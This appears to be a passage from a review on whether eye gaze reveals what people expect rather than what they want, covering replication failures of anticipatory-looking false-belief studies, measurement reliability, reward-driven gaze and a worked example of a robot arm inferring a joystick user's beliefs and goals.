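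### How many looks an observer needs

Suppose one user thinks the arm moves straight and another thinks it veers right, so that they expect the gripper to arrive at places 2 degrees apart in their view. Each user's looks centre on the place they expect, but scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. An observer averages $n$ looks and picks the belief that predicts a place closer to the average. If the errors on different looks are independent, the observer picks the wrong belief with probability

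$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two places, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single look, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.05 at about −1.64. With one look the observer is wrong 37% of the time, and with 10 looks 15%. It takes 25 looks to bring the error down to 5%.

That figure depends on three assumptions: the user's belief stays the same, the errors are independent, and the looks have no constant offset. The table shows how often the observer picks the wrong belief if one of these assumptions is false.

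| What happens | 1 look | 25 looks | Unlimited looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 37% | 5% | 0% |
| The user learns, and the 2-degree difference shrinks by a tenth after each look | 37% | 22% | 22% |
| Errors on any two looks have a correlation of 0.1 | 37% | 18% | 15% |
| A constant offset of 1 degree shifts the looks towards the other place | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Users learn about the arm by watching it, so their later looks are weaker and weaker evidence of what they believed at first. The 22% in the table is for an observer who already gives the early looks more weight. An experimenter could slow the learning by stopping the arm before the user sees where it goes. The model that Harris and colleagues fitted to racquetball players' gaze instead tracks the belief as it changes, but it must also estimate how fast the person learns.

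Tiredness or a slipping headset, for example, can push several looks in the same direction, so their errors are correlated. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 limits how precise an estimate can be, however many looks it combines.

The offset does the most damage. If a user expects a straight path and the offset shifts their looks halfway towards the place the other user expects, the observer's guesses about the first user are no better than chance. Guesses about the other user become more accurate, so the observer's overall success rate may hide the problem. A headset tracker accurate only to 0.5 to 1.1 degrees could produce an offset this large. At two metres, that error is about 2 to 4 cm, enough to confuse two tea bags lying side by side.

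Asking the user to look at a known point would reveal an offset in the tracker, but not one in the user's own habits. The novices in the experiment by Mann and colleagues looked several degrees above the point where the ball would bounce, and accurate equipment would not have removed that offset. Comparing a person's looks with their earlier looks cancels both kinds of offset but adds noise, because both sets of looks contain errors. To tell a 2-degree change from no change with 5% error, the observer would need about 49 looks before the change and 49 after.

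### Looks that never happen

In *Mindreading in the balance* (Zani, Butterfill and Low, 2020), 42 adults watched a woman put her ring in one of two boxes. The experimenter then moved the ring to the other box, either in front of her or while she faced a corner with loud noise playing in her headphones. Eye-tracking glasses recorded which box each adult looked at first, before the woman showed which one she would open.

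Only 24 of the 42 participants looked clearly at either box. Another 11 looked somewhere else, and the eye tracker failed to follow the eyes of the other seven. If one person produced usable looks at this rate, an observer would need about 44 trials to collect 25 usable looks.

The first looks that did occur did not differ reliably between adults who knew the woman had seen the experimenter move the ring and adults who knew she had not (p = 0.24). But the total time they spent looking at each box did differ. They spent 46% of the time looking at the box with the ring if she had seen the move, and 12% if she had not.

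A person who does not look ahead may still have a firm expectation. Teglas and Bonatti (2016), in *Infants anticipate probabilistic but not deterministic outcomes*, found that 12-month-olds looked ahead to the probable outcome of an uncertain event. When only one outcome was physically possible, they did not look ahead to it, but were surprised when it did not happen. Teglas and Bonatti suggest that infants weigh the information they would gain by looking ahead against the effort it takes.

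If adults do the same, a user who is certain the arm will reach the cup may not look at it beforehand. An observer who discarded every trial without an anticipatory look would then lose the trials on which the user was most confident, and would underestimate the user's confidence.

### The false-belief experiments

The best-documented failure of anticipatory looking comes from research on whether young children understand that other people can be wrong. *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds* (Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 2007) reported that 25-month-olds looked to where a mistaken person was about to reach. The finding became important evidence that children understand false beliefs years before they can answer questions about them.

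The children watched videos of a woman behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet put a ball in one of the boxes, the windows lit up with a chime, and the woman reached through the window above the ball. The test came after two such trials. The woman turned away, and the puppet took the ball out of the scene. When she turned back and the windows lit up, a child who understood her mistake should have looked at the window above the box where she had last seen the ball.

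Children who don't try to predict what the woman will do can't show whether they understand her belief. The researchers therefore analysed only children who had looked at the correct window in the second practice trial, when she knew where the ball was. They tested 36 children and analysed 20, most of whom looked at the correct window in the test.

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the experiment with the original videos and 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. Two of the original researchers took part. After exclusions for inattention, procedural errors and missing looks, 90 children remained. In the second practice trial, 49 of the 90 looked first to the correct side, and 22 of those 49 also looked first to the correct side in the test.

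These numbers are very close to what random looking would produce. If 90 children looked left or right at random, about 45 would pass the practice trial, and 22 or 23 of those would be correct in the test. In the original study, 20 of 31 children passed the practice trial, but random looking would produce at least that many passes about 7% of the time. Kampis and colleagues acknowledge that the original criterion may not have selected children who were predicting the woman's action.

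Their data also show a systematic bias. Children tended to look longer at the right-hand window, which was correct in one version of the test and wrong in the other, so they spent 54% of their looking time on the correct window in the first version and only 33% in the second. Across the whole group, using both versions kept this bias from being mistaken for an understanding of beliefs. But an observer who sees one child in one trial cannot tell a preference for the right-hand side from an expectation.

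Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues filmed their own close copies of the videos and tested adults as well (*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, 2018). The table shows how few participants remained in each study after exclusions.

| Study | Participants | Tested | Analysed | First looked to the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southgate, Senju and Csibra | 25-month-olds | 36 | 20 | most |
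| Schuwerk and colleagues, first experiment | two- and three-year-olds | 48 | 20 | 7 |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, second experiment | 25-month-olds | 78 | 17 | 6 |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, second experiment | adults | 115 | 54 | 36 |
| Kampis and colleagues | two-year-olds | 160 | 49 | 22 |

The adults did better than chance (p = 0.02), but this result excludes the quarter of those tested who did not look at the correct window in the practice trial. When Schuwerk and colleagues included those who had failed the practice trial but looked at a window in the test, 46 of 75 adults were correct, which could be chance (p = 0.06). The participants who failed the practice trial had watched the screen about as much as the others, so a general lack of interest does not explain the failures.

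Adults can easily work out where a mistaken person will reach, so their errors help show how reliable the method is. Kampis and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Leslie in which adults looked to the correct place if the ball had left the scene, but not if it was in the other box. In the second case, the adults presumably still knew what the person would do, but their gaze did not show it. Other researchers have also failed to reproduce results of this kind with adults. Kulke and Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies of this ability, 36 of which used anticipatory looking, and found fewer full successes than failures and partial successes combined.

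ManyBabies 2, an international project, then tried to design a better test. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports the first results, from 521 toddlers and 703 adults, and Zimmer (2025) gives a detailed account in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. Participants watched an animated bear chase a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. In pilot studies, about 69% of both toddlers' and adults' first looks went to the exit where the bear was about to appear. To allow for eye-tracker error, the researchers enlarged the area around each exit by a quarter on every side.

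The test was simpler than a false-belief test. The mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other, and the bear either saw this or was away. Participants should have looked more towards the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was. By the researchers' model, adults did, spending about 58% of their looking time on that exit when the bear knew and 38% when it did not. Toddlers showed the opposite pattern, with about 56% when the bear knew and 66% when it did not.

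Taken at face value, the toddlers' gaze would mean that they expected an ignorant bear to find the mouse more reliably than a knowledgeable one. The researchers suggest instead that the toddlers may have lost track of the story in the version with the knowledgeable bear, where the bear left and came back while the mouse was in the first box, then watched the mouse move to the other. They also note that the two versions differed slightly in timing.

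These failures suggest that some tasks do not reliably make people look where they expect something to happen. As Kampis and colleagues stress, the failures do not show that toddlers can't understand false beliefs, because the children did not look ahead reliably even when no false belief was involved.

They also don't show that gaze is equally unreliable when people are acting themselves. A child watching a video gains little by looking at the correct window, whereas a player about to hit a ball needs to see where it goes. The player also has to predict only the ball, not what someone else believes. Even so, the novices in Mann and colleagues' study made no predictive saccade in a third of trials. Before using gaze in a new task, researchers could check how often people look ahead when their expectations are not in doubt, which is what the practice trials were meant to do.

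### From a group to one person

A result can be almost certain for a group and still be of little use for judging an individual. The ManyBabies 2 data fitted a model in which adults' first looks depended on what the bear knew more than 1,000 times better than a model in which they did not. By the better model's estimates, an adult's first look went to the mouse's exit 62% of the time if the bear knew where the mouse was, and 40% if it did not. Suppose an observer doesn't know whether an adult thinks the bear knows, and considers both equally likely. If the adult looks first at the mouse's exit, the probability that they think the bear knows is

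$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.62}{0.5 \times 0.62 + 0.5 \times 0.40} \approx 0.61$$

To be right 95% of the time, the observer would need about 54 independent first looks from the same adult. Each adult in the experiment had two test trials.

People who looked ahead more in the practice trials were not much more likely to look ahead in the test. For toddlers, Zimmer gives correlations of 0.15 when the bear knew where the mouse was and 0.11 when it did not, and the second could be due to chance. There was no significant correlation for adults. A correlation of 0.15 means that one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The correlations are low partly because a single test trial is a very noisy measure. If two single looks by the same person had a correlation of 0.15, the averages of two sets of 23 looks would have a correlation of about 0.8, provided the person's expectation stayed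 the same.

An experiment designed to produce a strong, uniform effect may be poor at measuring differences between people. James, Minnihan and Watson (2023) explain why in *Language Experience Predicts Eye Movements During Online Auditory Comprehension*. An effect is easiest to detect if everyone shows it to a similar degree, but researchers can rank people reliably only if they differ. Hedge, Powell and Sumner call this the reliability paradox. Such findings had raised doubts about well-established tasks, so Clark, Birch-Hurst and colleagues (2022) retested 160 students for *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science*.

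Researchers often measure reliability with the intraclass correlation. It is 1 if repeated measurements of the same person agree perfectly, and close to 0 if they agree no better than measurements of different people. Basic eye movements do fairly well:

- In *Reliability of a Smooth Pursuit Eye-Tracking System (EyeGuide Focus)*, 72 people followed a moving target three times, and the intraclass correlation was 0.79. The device could not track the pupils of three other adults.
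- *Aging Effects and Test–Retest Reliability of Inhibitory Control for Saccadic Eye Movements* gives values of 0.58 to 0.77 for younger adults who had to look away from a target. The value was only 0.52 for their errors when looking towards one, probably because they made errors on just 1.3% of trials and so hardly differed.
- *Test–retest reliability of eye tracking measures in a computerized Trail Making Test* gives values of 0.54 to 0.65 for the total distance that people's eyes travelled during a cognitive test, and people improved with practice.

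But these figures measure how consistently people move their eyes, not how well their eye movements reveal what they expect. High agreement from one week to the next may even be a bad sign in a measure of belief. Someone who always looks to the right will score consistently whatever they expect, while someone who has learned how the arm works should look in a different place the second time.

A better test would compare looks from the same session, while the person's belief is roughly constant. James and colleagues did this in a study where people looked at pictures while listening to sentences. On hearing "the boy will eat", a listener can look at the only edible object, a cake, before the speaker names it, but "the boy will move" gives no such clue. The effect is how much more a person looks at the cake before it is named when the verb is "eat" than when it is "move". The researchers split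 each person's trials at random into two halves and compared the size of the effect in each.

Differences are usually less reliable than the measurements behind them. If looking times in two conditions each have a reliability of $r$, vary by the same amount and have a correlation of $c$ with each other, the reliability of the difference is

$$\frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

If two measurements each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Taking the difference removes a person's constant habits, but also much of what made the original measurements consistent.

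Some of the variation in people's gaze has nothing to do with what they expect. James and colleagues found that people with more language experience, such as a larger vocabulary or more time spent reading, were generally better at looking at the right object. Two listeners may expect the word "cake" equally, yet the one who reads less may look later. An observer who judged how strongly people expect a word by how quickly they look would wrongly think this listener was less sure.

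Pupil responses vary between people too. Many of the racquetball players in the experiment by Harris and colleagues did not show the pupil response to surprise seen in the group as a whole. An observer would need to know whether a player shows this response, and whether the player would respond the same way on another day, before using the pupil to estimate surprise.

### Combining signals

An observer may be able to make up for the weakness of one signal by adding others. If $k$ signals are equally informative and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they are worth as much as

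$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent signals. Four signals with uncorrelated errors are worth four. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only 1.6, and no number of further signals of this kind can be worth more than two.

Measures from the same eye tracker may overlap a great deal. In *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, the side that infants looked at first and the share of time they spent looking at that side had a correlation of 0.77. This is to be expected, since the first look also counts towards the looking time. If the measures' errors were correlated to the same degree, the two together would be equivalent to about 1.13 independent measures. The observer can also lose both measures and the pupil size because of one blink.

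Separate signals of surprise can agree because arousal causes them both, even when the person is not surprised. Suppose a surprised person is aroused 80% of the time, and an unsurprised person is aroused 20% of the time, perhaps by a noise or a difficult task. An aroused person has a 90% chance of showing widened pupils and a 90% chance of pausing. For someone who is not aroused, each chance is 10%. If the observer starts with a 50% probability that the person is surprised, the evidence changes it as follows.

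| What the observer sees | Treating the signals as independent | Allowing for arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Wider pupils | 74% | 74% |
| Wider pupils and a pause | 89% | 79% |
| Any number of further signs of arousal | approaches 100% | never above 80% |

Each further sign makes it more certain that the person is aroused, but does not show why. An observer who ignored that arousal causes all of these signs would become almost sure that the person was surprised, when the probability was at most 80%. The observer also needs a signal that does not depend on arousal, such as where the person looked before the event. Recording facial expressions would often add little, because most surprised people don't show it on their faces.

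Researchers can also use one signal when another is uninformative. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, 18-month-olds' pupil responses and anticipatory looks both indicated that they remembered where an object was. Nine-month-olds did not look ahead systematically, so the researchers had to rely on the infants' pupil responses.

Zani and colleagues had participants stand on a balance board, which measured how they shifted their weight, rather than where they looked, as the woman walked towards the boxes. On average, they leaned slightly towards the box where she thought her ring was (p = 0.012). The average positions in the two conditions were 1.6 mm apart, and individuals varied by about as much. If the leaning follows a normal distribution, someone guessing a person's condition from their lean would be wrong about a third of the time.

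A balance board doesn't lose data when someone blinks, so combining it with an eye tracker could leave fewer trials without any signal. But the same cue may have affected both gaze and posture. The woman was working with the experimenter and knew what she was going to do, and Zani and colleagues acknowledge that her movements or breathing may have unconsciously influenced the participants. If she gave away which box she would choose, participants could have looked and leaned towards it without working out what she believed. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment on a screen, where they could control what participants see.

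## Whether the signals separate expectation from desire

Averaging over many observations can establish that a user looks at the left-hand cup 80% of the time, but it does not show whether the user expects the arm to go there or wants it to.

Most of the signals, including corrections and facial expressions, depend on desire as well as expectation. Anticipatory gaze more plausibly depends on expectation alone. A tennis player who wants to see the ball bounce has to look where they think it will land, even if they hope it will land somewhere else.

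### From gaze to belief, and from belief to reward

If gaze does depend on expectation alone, an observer can solve the problem that choices leave open. The argument has three premises:

1. People look at the place where they predict an outcome will happen.
2. Where they look does not depend on how much they want the outcome.
3. The prediction behind their looks comes from the same internal dynamics model that guides their choices.

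Gaze would then show what the person believes about the dynamics. Once the observer knew that, the person's choices would show the reward.

Take the user with a joystick and two cups. Let $r$ be the probability they give to the stick being reversed, and let the left-hand cup be worth $\Delta$ more to them than the right-hand one. By the softmax rule,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{push right})}{P(\text{push left})} = (2r - 1)\,\Delta$$

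If the user pushes right nine times in ten, the left-hand side of the equation is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Many pairs of $r$ and $\Delta$ give this value. Suppose that after pushing right, the user looks towards the left-hand cup 80% of the time, and that this share equals the probability they give to the arm going there. Then $r$ is 0.8 and $\Delta$ is 2.2 divided by 0.6, or about 3.7, so the user wants the left-hand cup. An observer who assumed that the user understood the stick ($r = 0$) would conclude that the right-hand cup was worth 2.2 more to them.

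### Looking where there is something to learn

The experiments with bouncing balls support the idea that people look where they predict something will happen, but people may also look where they expect to learn something. *Probability of Seeing Increases Saccadic Readiness* describes an experiment in which targets at one location were more likely than targets elsewhere to stay visible after people moved their eyes to them. People looked at those targets sooner and more often, and found it harder to stop themselves from looking. The experiment offered no money, and the article suggests that seeing something can itself reward an eye movement.

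The most informative place to look is often, but not always, where the outcome is likely to occur. A user who is sure the arm will reach the left-hand cup, but can't tell whether the right-hand cup is full, may look at the right-hand one.

The calculation with the two cups depends on a stronger assumption, that the share of looks equals the probability. Someone who always looks at the more likely place will look left whether they think the stick is 60% or 95% likely to be reversed. Their gaze would show which result they think is more likely but not by how much, so the observer could not calculate the value of the cup.

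### Food that people no longer want

Outcome devaluation, which makes an outcome less wanted without changing its probability, is the most direct test of whether gaze depends on desire. One research group used it in four experiments with snacks.

In the first experiment, 40 people who had not eaten for at least six hours tasted six snacks and chose their favourite. They then watched a screen where abstract images predicted what would happen next. After one image, a video of a hand putting the chosen snack into a bag appeared on the left 70% of the time. After another, it appeared on the right 70% of the time, and after a third there was usually no snack. For three seconds between the image and the video, the screen showed only the empty frames where a video might appear, and the researchers measured how long people looked at each side. They also measured pupil size shortly after each image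 appeared. At the end of each session, people received snacks to eat in proportion to the number of videos.

People learned to look at the side where they could expect the snack (p < 0.001 for each side), and their pupils were slightly larger after the images that predicted it (p = 0.041). Half of them then ate the snack until they no longer found it palatable, while the others took a break. In the next test, the images appeared again without snacks.

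A fall in hunger might affect everything a person does, so the second experiment used two snacks, one sweet and one savoury. Each of the 20 participants filled up on only one. The researchers could then compare images that predicted the snack the participant had just eaten with images that predicted the other. Each effect size in the table is a share of the variation that the other factors in the analysis leave unexplained.

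| | First experiment (40 people) | Second experiment (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | people who ate and people who did not | the snack they had eaten and the other snack |
| Effect of eating on the pupil | 0.115 (p = 0.032) | 0.298 (p = 0.010) |
| Effect of eating on gaze | 0.013 (p = 0.478) | 0.002 (p = 0.843) |
| 90% confidence interval for the effect on gaze | 0 to 0.121 | 0 to 0.100 |

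When people no longer wanted a snack, their pupils responded less to the image that predicted it, but they still looked at the side where they had learned to expect the snack. In the first experiment, people in both groups looked less at that side once the snacks stopped appearing. So their gaze seems to have responded to how likely the snack was to appear, although they could also have looked less because they were tired or bored.

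These small experiments do not prove that gaze is independent of desire. In the first experiment, the confidence interval for gaze reaches 0.121, which is more than the estimated effect on the pupil, so eating could have affected gaze as much as the pupil without the researchers detecting it. The second experiment is stronger evidence, because its interval for gaze ends well below the estimate for the pupil. In both experiments, people's ratings of the snack fell only from pleasant to about neutral, so the results do not show where people look when they expect something they want to avoid.

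### Looking as a way of getting something

People might have looked at the expected side because they thought, perhaps without realising it, that looking there helped produce the snack. The third experiment tested this by making the snack depend on where its 42 participants looked. After some images they had to look at the side where the video was about to appear, and after others at the opposite side.

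People spent less time looking at the required side when the snack was due on the other side (p = 0.025), so the expected location seems to have drawn their eyes even when looking there did not help. Half of the participants then ate their fill, and afterwards they spent much less time than the others looking where they had to look to win the snack (p < 0.001). When the snack was due on the other side, they looked at its expected location about as much as before, with a slight increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.20).

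The researchers conclude that looking to obtain something depends on desire, while looking at the expected location continues without it. The second claim is less secure, because a person who stops looking at one side has more time to look at the other, which could hide a drop in how strongly the expected location attracts their gaze.

When a user stares at a cup to select it for an assistive robot, they are using the look to get something, so it depends on what they want. Looks that have no effect on the robot would be better evidence of what the user expects.

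The fourth experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the premise that desire plays no part. Some images predicted the usual video of a snack, and others predicted a very similar video in which the hand was empty. Each video was equally likely to appear on its expected side, but the 33 people in the analysis looked longer at the place where they expected the snack than at the place where they expected the empty hand (p = 0.001). The researchers were testing whether anything conspicuous would attract gaze in the same way, and they concluded that reward mattered.

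But if people look more both where an outcome is likelier and where it is better, an observer can't tell from a long look whether it reflects expectation or desire. One explanation for all four experiments is that people learn to look where they expect something they want, and keep looking there after they stop wanting it. Gaze would then depend on what they wanted while they were learning, but hardly at all on what they want now. Hungry people may also have found the video of food more interesting to watch.

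### Evidence from brain scans

The same group later repeated the design with two snacks while 29 people lay in a brain scanner. After people had filled up on one snack, black patches covered the places where the videos appeared, so nobody could learn anything new about the outcomes. The pupil response again fell for the snack they had eaten (p < 0.0001). The effect on gaze was in the same direction but was not significant (p = 0.071).

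The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are with and without an effect. The gaze data were about 3.8 times more probable if eating had no effect. This is moderate support for independence, but it is weakened by a p-value that came fairly close to significance in the opposite direction.

The researchers searched the scans for activity that tracked the reward prediction error or the state prediction error, which measures how unexpected an event is regardless of its value. Activity in a region that includes the ventral striatum, which is involved in learning about reward, tracked the reward prediction error and differed between the wanted and the unwanted snack (p = 0.016). The regions that tracked the state prediction error showed no significant difference between the snacks.

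A further analysis looked for brain regions whose activity showed which snack a person expected or which side they expected it on. Eating affected one of the regions that represented the taste, but none of those that represented the side. The analysis used a lenient threshold to choose the regions, and the researchers ask for more data before drawing firm conclusions. If the pattern is real, the brain represents where something will happen partly independently of how good it will be, and gaze would be a better measure of where a person expects something than of what they expect there.

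A larger pupil in response to a cue might mean that the person is unsure what will happen, rather than that they want it. In *Pupil dilation as an implicit measure of appetitive Pavlovian learning* (Pietrock, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2019), twenty-nine hungry and thirsty people learned that one of two faces predicted a sip of juice. Their pupils widened more at that face and they looked at it for longer, but the changes in pupil size from trial to trial best fitted a model in which a cue receives more attention if what followed it has recently been surprising.

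### Rewards that attract the eyes

Other experiments show more clearly that rewards can attract gaze, even against a person's interests. In *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli*, Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024) asked students to look as quickly as possible at a diamond among several circles. One circle was coloured, and its colour showed whether the student could win a fruit worth 500 points or one worth 10. Students who looked at the coloured circle first won nothing.

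In such tasks, people mistakenly look at an item in the colour that signals the larger reward more often than at one in the other colour. The target is never there, so they have no reason to expect it, and they would rather not look. These looks are therefore not evidence that people expect the target there or currently want to look there.

Le and colleagues then told some students that both fruits were now worth 10 points, and others that both were worth 500. The students' eyes still went to the colour that had signalled the more valuable fruit, even when they continued to see which fruit they had won. In another experiment, the two fruits swapped values. Students did not change where they looked when they were told about the swap, but they did after winning the fruits at their new values. Le and colleagues suggest that people made the effort to change an old habit only when one fruit was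 still worth more than the other.

These results agree with the snack experiments in that gaze did not follow a change in value that people merely knew about. They also show how past rewards can mislead an observer. If a robot arm used to bring a user sweets from the left of the table, the user's eyes may go left long after they have stopped expecting or wanting sweets there. Earlier devaluation studies had conflicting results. Le and colleagues describe one in which a bias towards an image that had predicted the smell of chocolate seemed to weaken after people ate. They also describe others, including work by De Tommaso and Turatto, in which a similar bias for a drink did not weaken. People lost nothing by attending to these images, so some may have done it deliberately.

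The bias occurs even when the rewarded stimulus is not conspicuous. *Don't let it distract you*, by Failing and others, describes an experiment in which every shape was coloured, so the shape signalling a reward did not stand out. That shape still captured the eyes more often when it signalled a high reward, especially in the fastest saccades. Reward can also bias gaze towards a location. Camara, Manohar and Husain (2013), in *Past rewards capture spatial attention and action choices*, found that distractors attracted more looks at a previously rewarded location, even when looking there now led to a punishment. The people most distracted in this way were also more likely to choose that location when they had a free choice.

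*Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* (Bucker and Theeuwes, 2016) reports that colours paired with reward can capture attention even when people do not have to earn the reward. The rewards in that study arrived automatically after coloured stimuli that were irrelevant to the task. But the consequences of looking also have some influence. In *Learning to avoid looking* (Pearson and Le Pelley, 2020), colours that signalled larger rewards drew the eyes more, while the loss that followed from looking at them had a separate, competing effect.

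### Saccades that follow expected value

Rewards also affect how soon a saccade starts. Dorris and Munoz (1998), in *Saccadic Probability Influences Motor Preparation Signals and Time to Saccadic Initiation*, found that this timing depends on how probable the saccade is, so it could indicate expectation. Milstein and Dorris (2007), in *The Influence of Expected Value on Saccadic Preparation*, varied the probability and size of a reward for looking at a target on the left or right. Reaction times and mistaken looks at distractors followed expected value (probability multiplied by size) more closely than probability or size alone.

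This is a problem for an observer who wants to know the probability. Suppose looking to one side offers an 80% chance of one point and looking to the other offers a 20% chance of four points. Both have an expected value of 0.8 points, so a person would be equally ready to look either way, despite thinking one side is four times as likely to yield points. The review *Vision as oculomotor reward* lists further studies in which people expecting money, or monkeys expecting food, made faster or more accurate saccades.

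The effect of reward seems to depend heavily on whether people have to choose. Wolf, Heuer and colleagues (2017), in *The necessity to choose causes the effects of reward on saccade preparation*, measured how quickly 25 people looked at a single target. A target was worth nine points on one side and one point on the other. Some blocks also included trials where both targets appeared and people could choose between them. The table shows how much later people started a saccade to the less valuable target when it appeared alone.

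| Share of trials with a choice | Delay, nine points against one | Delay, six points against four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 ms | 8 ms |
| 25% | 29 ms | 22 ms |
| 75% | 52 ms | 45 ms |

In a further experiment with eight people, Wolf and colleagues reversed the rewards, so that the side worth more in a choice was worth less when its target appeared alone. People were now 57 milliseconds slower to look at the more valuable single target, which was on the side they rejected when they had a choice. The delay therefore came from having learned to reject a target, and hardly at all from its current value.

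If this applies more widely, an observer could reduce the effect of desire by recording gaze when the person has nothing to choose. But the experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Milstein and Dorris measured how quickly people looked at something they could already see, whereas an anticipatory look goes to a place where nothing has happened yet. The snack experiments are closer to anticipatory looking, and although people had no choice in those either, the food still attracted more looks than the empty hand.

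Looking may also increase desire. McGinty (2019), in *Overt Attention toward Appetitive Cues Enhances Their Subjective Value*, showed two monkeys coloured squares that predicted a large amount of juice, a small amount or none. The longer a monkey looked at a square, the more likely it generally was to lick in anticipation later in the same trial. McGinty suggests that looking briefly raises the cue's value to the monkey, although a thirstier monkey might both look and lick more. The monkeys also did not always look longer at squares that predicted more juice, so their looking times did not simply track how good the expected outcome was.

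### Watching tennis with a purpose

A goal might change where people look even without a reward. In *Looking to Score*, Taya, Windridge and Osman (2012) showed 40 people short clips of a tennis match. In the second part of the experiment, half of them had to judge which player had won each point, while the others just watched.

The people with the judging task did not differ measurably from the others in saccade size, the time between saccades or how closely their gaze agreed with that of other viewers. But they believed they had looked differently. When ranking what they had attended to in the clips they had seen before, they placed the net and court lines higher (p = 0.021) and the umpire, audience and ball boys or girls lower (p = 0.013).

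This is weak evidence that gaze follows the ball and not the viewer's wishes. Someone who has to judge who won a point may not want either player to win. The three measures would also have missed a viewer who looked ahead to one end of the court slightly more often than the other. A more direct test would show the same rallies to supporters of each player and compare where they look just before the ball lands near the line.

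### When people's eyes and reports disagree

The vanishing ball trick shows how much a person's gaze can differ from their account of events. The magician throws a ball into the air twice, then pretends to throw it again while keeping it in his hand. In *There's more to magic than meets the eye*, Kuhn and Land report that 63% of observers said they saw the ball leave his hand, move upwards and disappear. These mistaken reports lead to the premise that gaze and choice draw on the same prediction.

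The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the viewers looked at the top of the screen only when the magician really threw the ball. An observer relying on gaze would have inferred that they did not expect the ball to be there, but their own accounts imply that they did.

Kuhn performed the trick himself, looking either up or at his hand during the false throw. According to Scientific American, people were nearly twice as likely to see the ball rise if he looked up. *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* adds that those who experienced the illusion had looked at his eyes. Looking at his eyes may have helped to cause the expectation, but it did not show where the viewers thought the ball was.

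The illusion does not depend entirely on such cues. Later experiments reproduced it without a misleading glance from the magician, and without any real throw beforehand. *Magic and cognition*, a review, takes the second result to mean that long-term knowledge of how objects move is enough to produce the illusion. *A framework for using magic to study the mind* also proposes that people see a ball that is not there because they expect a throw. People therefore had an expectation about how the ball would move that their eyes did not reveal.

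The implications for choices are less clear. The Psychologist attributes the result to separate brain systems for perception and action, with the eyes following what is actually visible. If the hands follow the same system as the eyes, gaze might be a good guide to how someone would try to catch the ball but a bad guide to how they would bet on where it is. The experiment does not settle this because it compared gaze with reports, not choices. Also, nothing was moving upwards for the eyes to follow.

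Some evidence from movement, such as the link between accurate gaze and accurate steering in the firefly task, favours a shared prediction. But the experiment with the rotated cursor suggests that one person can act on two predictions at once, one when aiming deliberately and another when adapting automatically. The premise is probably safest when the eyes guide the movement the observer is studying, as when a user steers a robot arm. It is riskier when the observer uses gaze to explain a considered decision, such as whether to buy the robot.

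### The two cups after a look to the left

The user with the joystick can now give the observer one more piece of evidence. Their push to the right left two main explanations equally likely: they want the right-hand cup and trust the stick, or they want the left-hand cup and think it is reversed. Suppose they then look left, and that this has a probability of 0.8 if they want the left-hand cup and think the stick is reversed, and 0.2 otherwise. Setting aside the possibility of a slip, Bayes' rule gives

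$$P(\text{wants left, stick reversed} \mid \text{push right, look left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

A single look identified the cup the user wanted, which a hundred pushes could not do. The observer did not need to know whether the look showed an expectation or a desire, because under both explanations the user expected the arm to reach that cup.

If we bring back the two explanations in which the push was a slip, we see that how we interpret gaze matters little here. The table gives the probability of each explanation after the push and the look, first assuming that people look four times in five at the cup they expect the arm to reach, then assuming that they look just as often at the cup they want.

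| The user wants | The user believes the stick is | After the push | If gaze follows expectation | If gaze follows desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right-hand cup | normal | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| left-hand cup | reversed | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| right-hand cup | reversed | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| left-hand cup | normal | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

If gaze follows expectation, there is a 0.80 probability that the user believes the stick is reversed and a 0.74 probability that they want the left-hand cup. If gaze follows desire, the two probabilities are swapped. A robot could help this user equally well under either interpretation, so its success would not be evidence that gaze measures expectation.

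The difference between expectation and desire matters when a user expects the arm to reach one cup but wants the other. For example, a user who wants the left-hand cup may watch a carer send the arm towards the right-hand one. If the user looks left, an observer who thinks gaze shows expectation will conclude that the user misunderstands how the arm works, when the user may only want the left-hand cup.

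### If gaze depends on both

Given the evidence on rewards, a more cautious observer would allow for some influence of desire. The finding that saccades follow expected value suggests a form for it. Suppose a person divides their looks between two places in proportion to the probability of an outcome there multiplied by its worth. Let $p$ be the probability they give to the arm going left, and let the cups be worth $m_L$ and $m_R$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

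$$\log \frac{P(\text{look left})}{P(\text{look right})} = \log \frac{p}{1-p} + \log \frac{m_L}{m_R}$$

A more general version lets each part count for more or less:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{look left})}{P(\text{look right})} = a \log \frac{p}{1-p} + b\,(V_L - V_R)$$

Here $V_L$ and $V_R$ are the values of the two outcomes, $a$ is the influence of expectation and $b$ is the influence of desire. The premise that desire does not affect gaze means that $b$ is zero. None of the studies above fitted this equation to its data, and the equation leaves out looks made to gather information and looks that persist because of past rewards.

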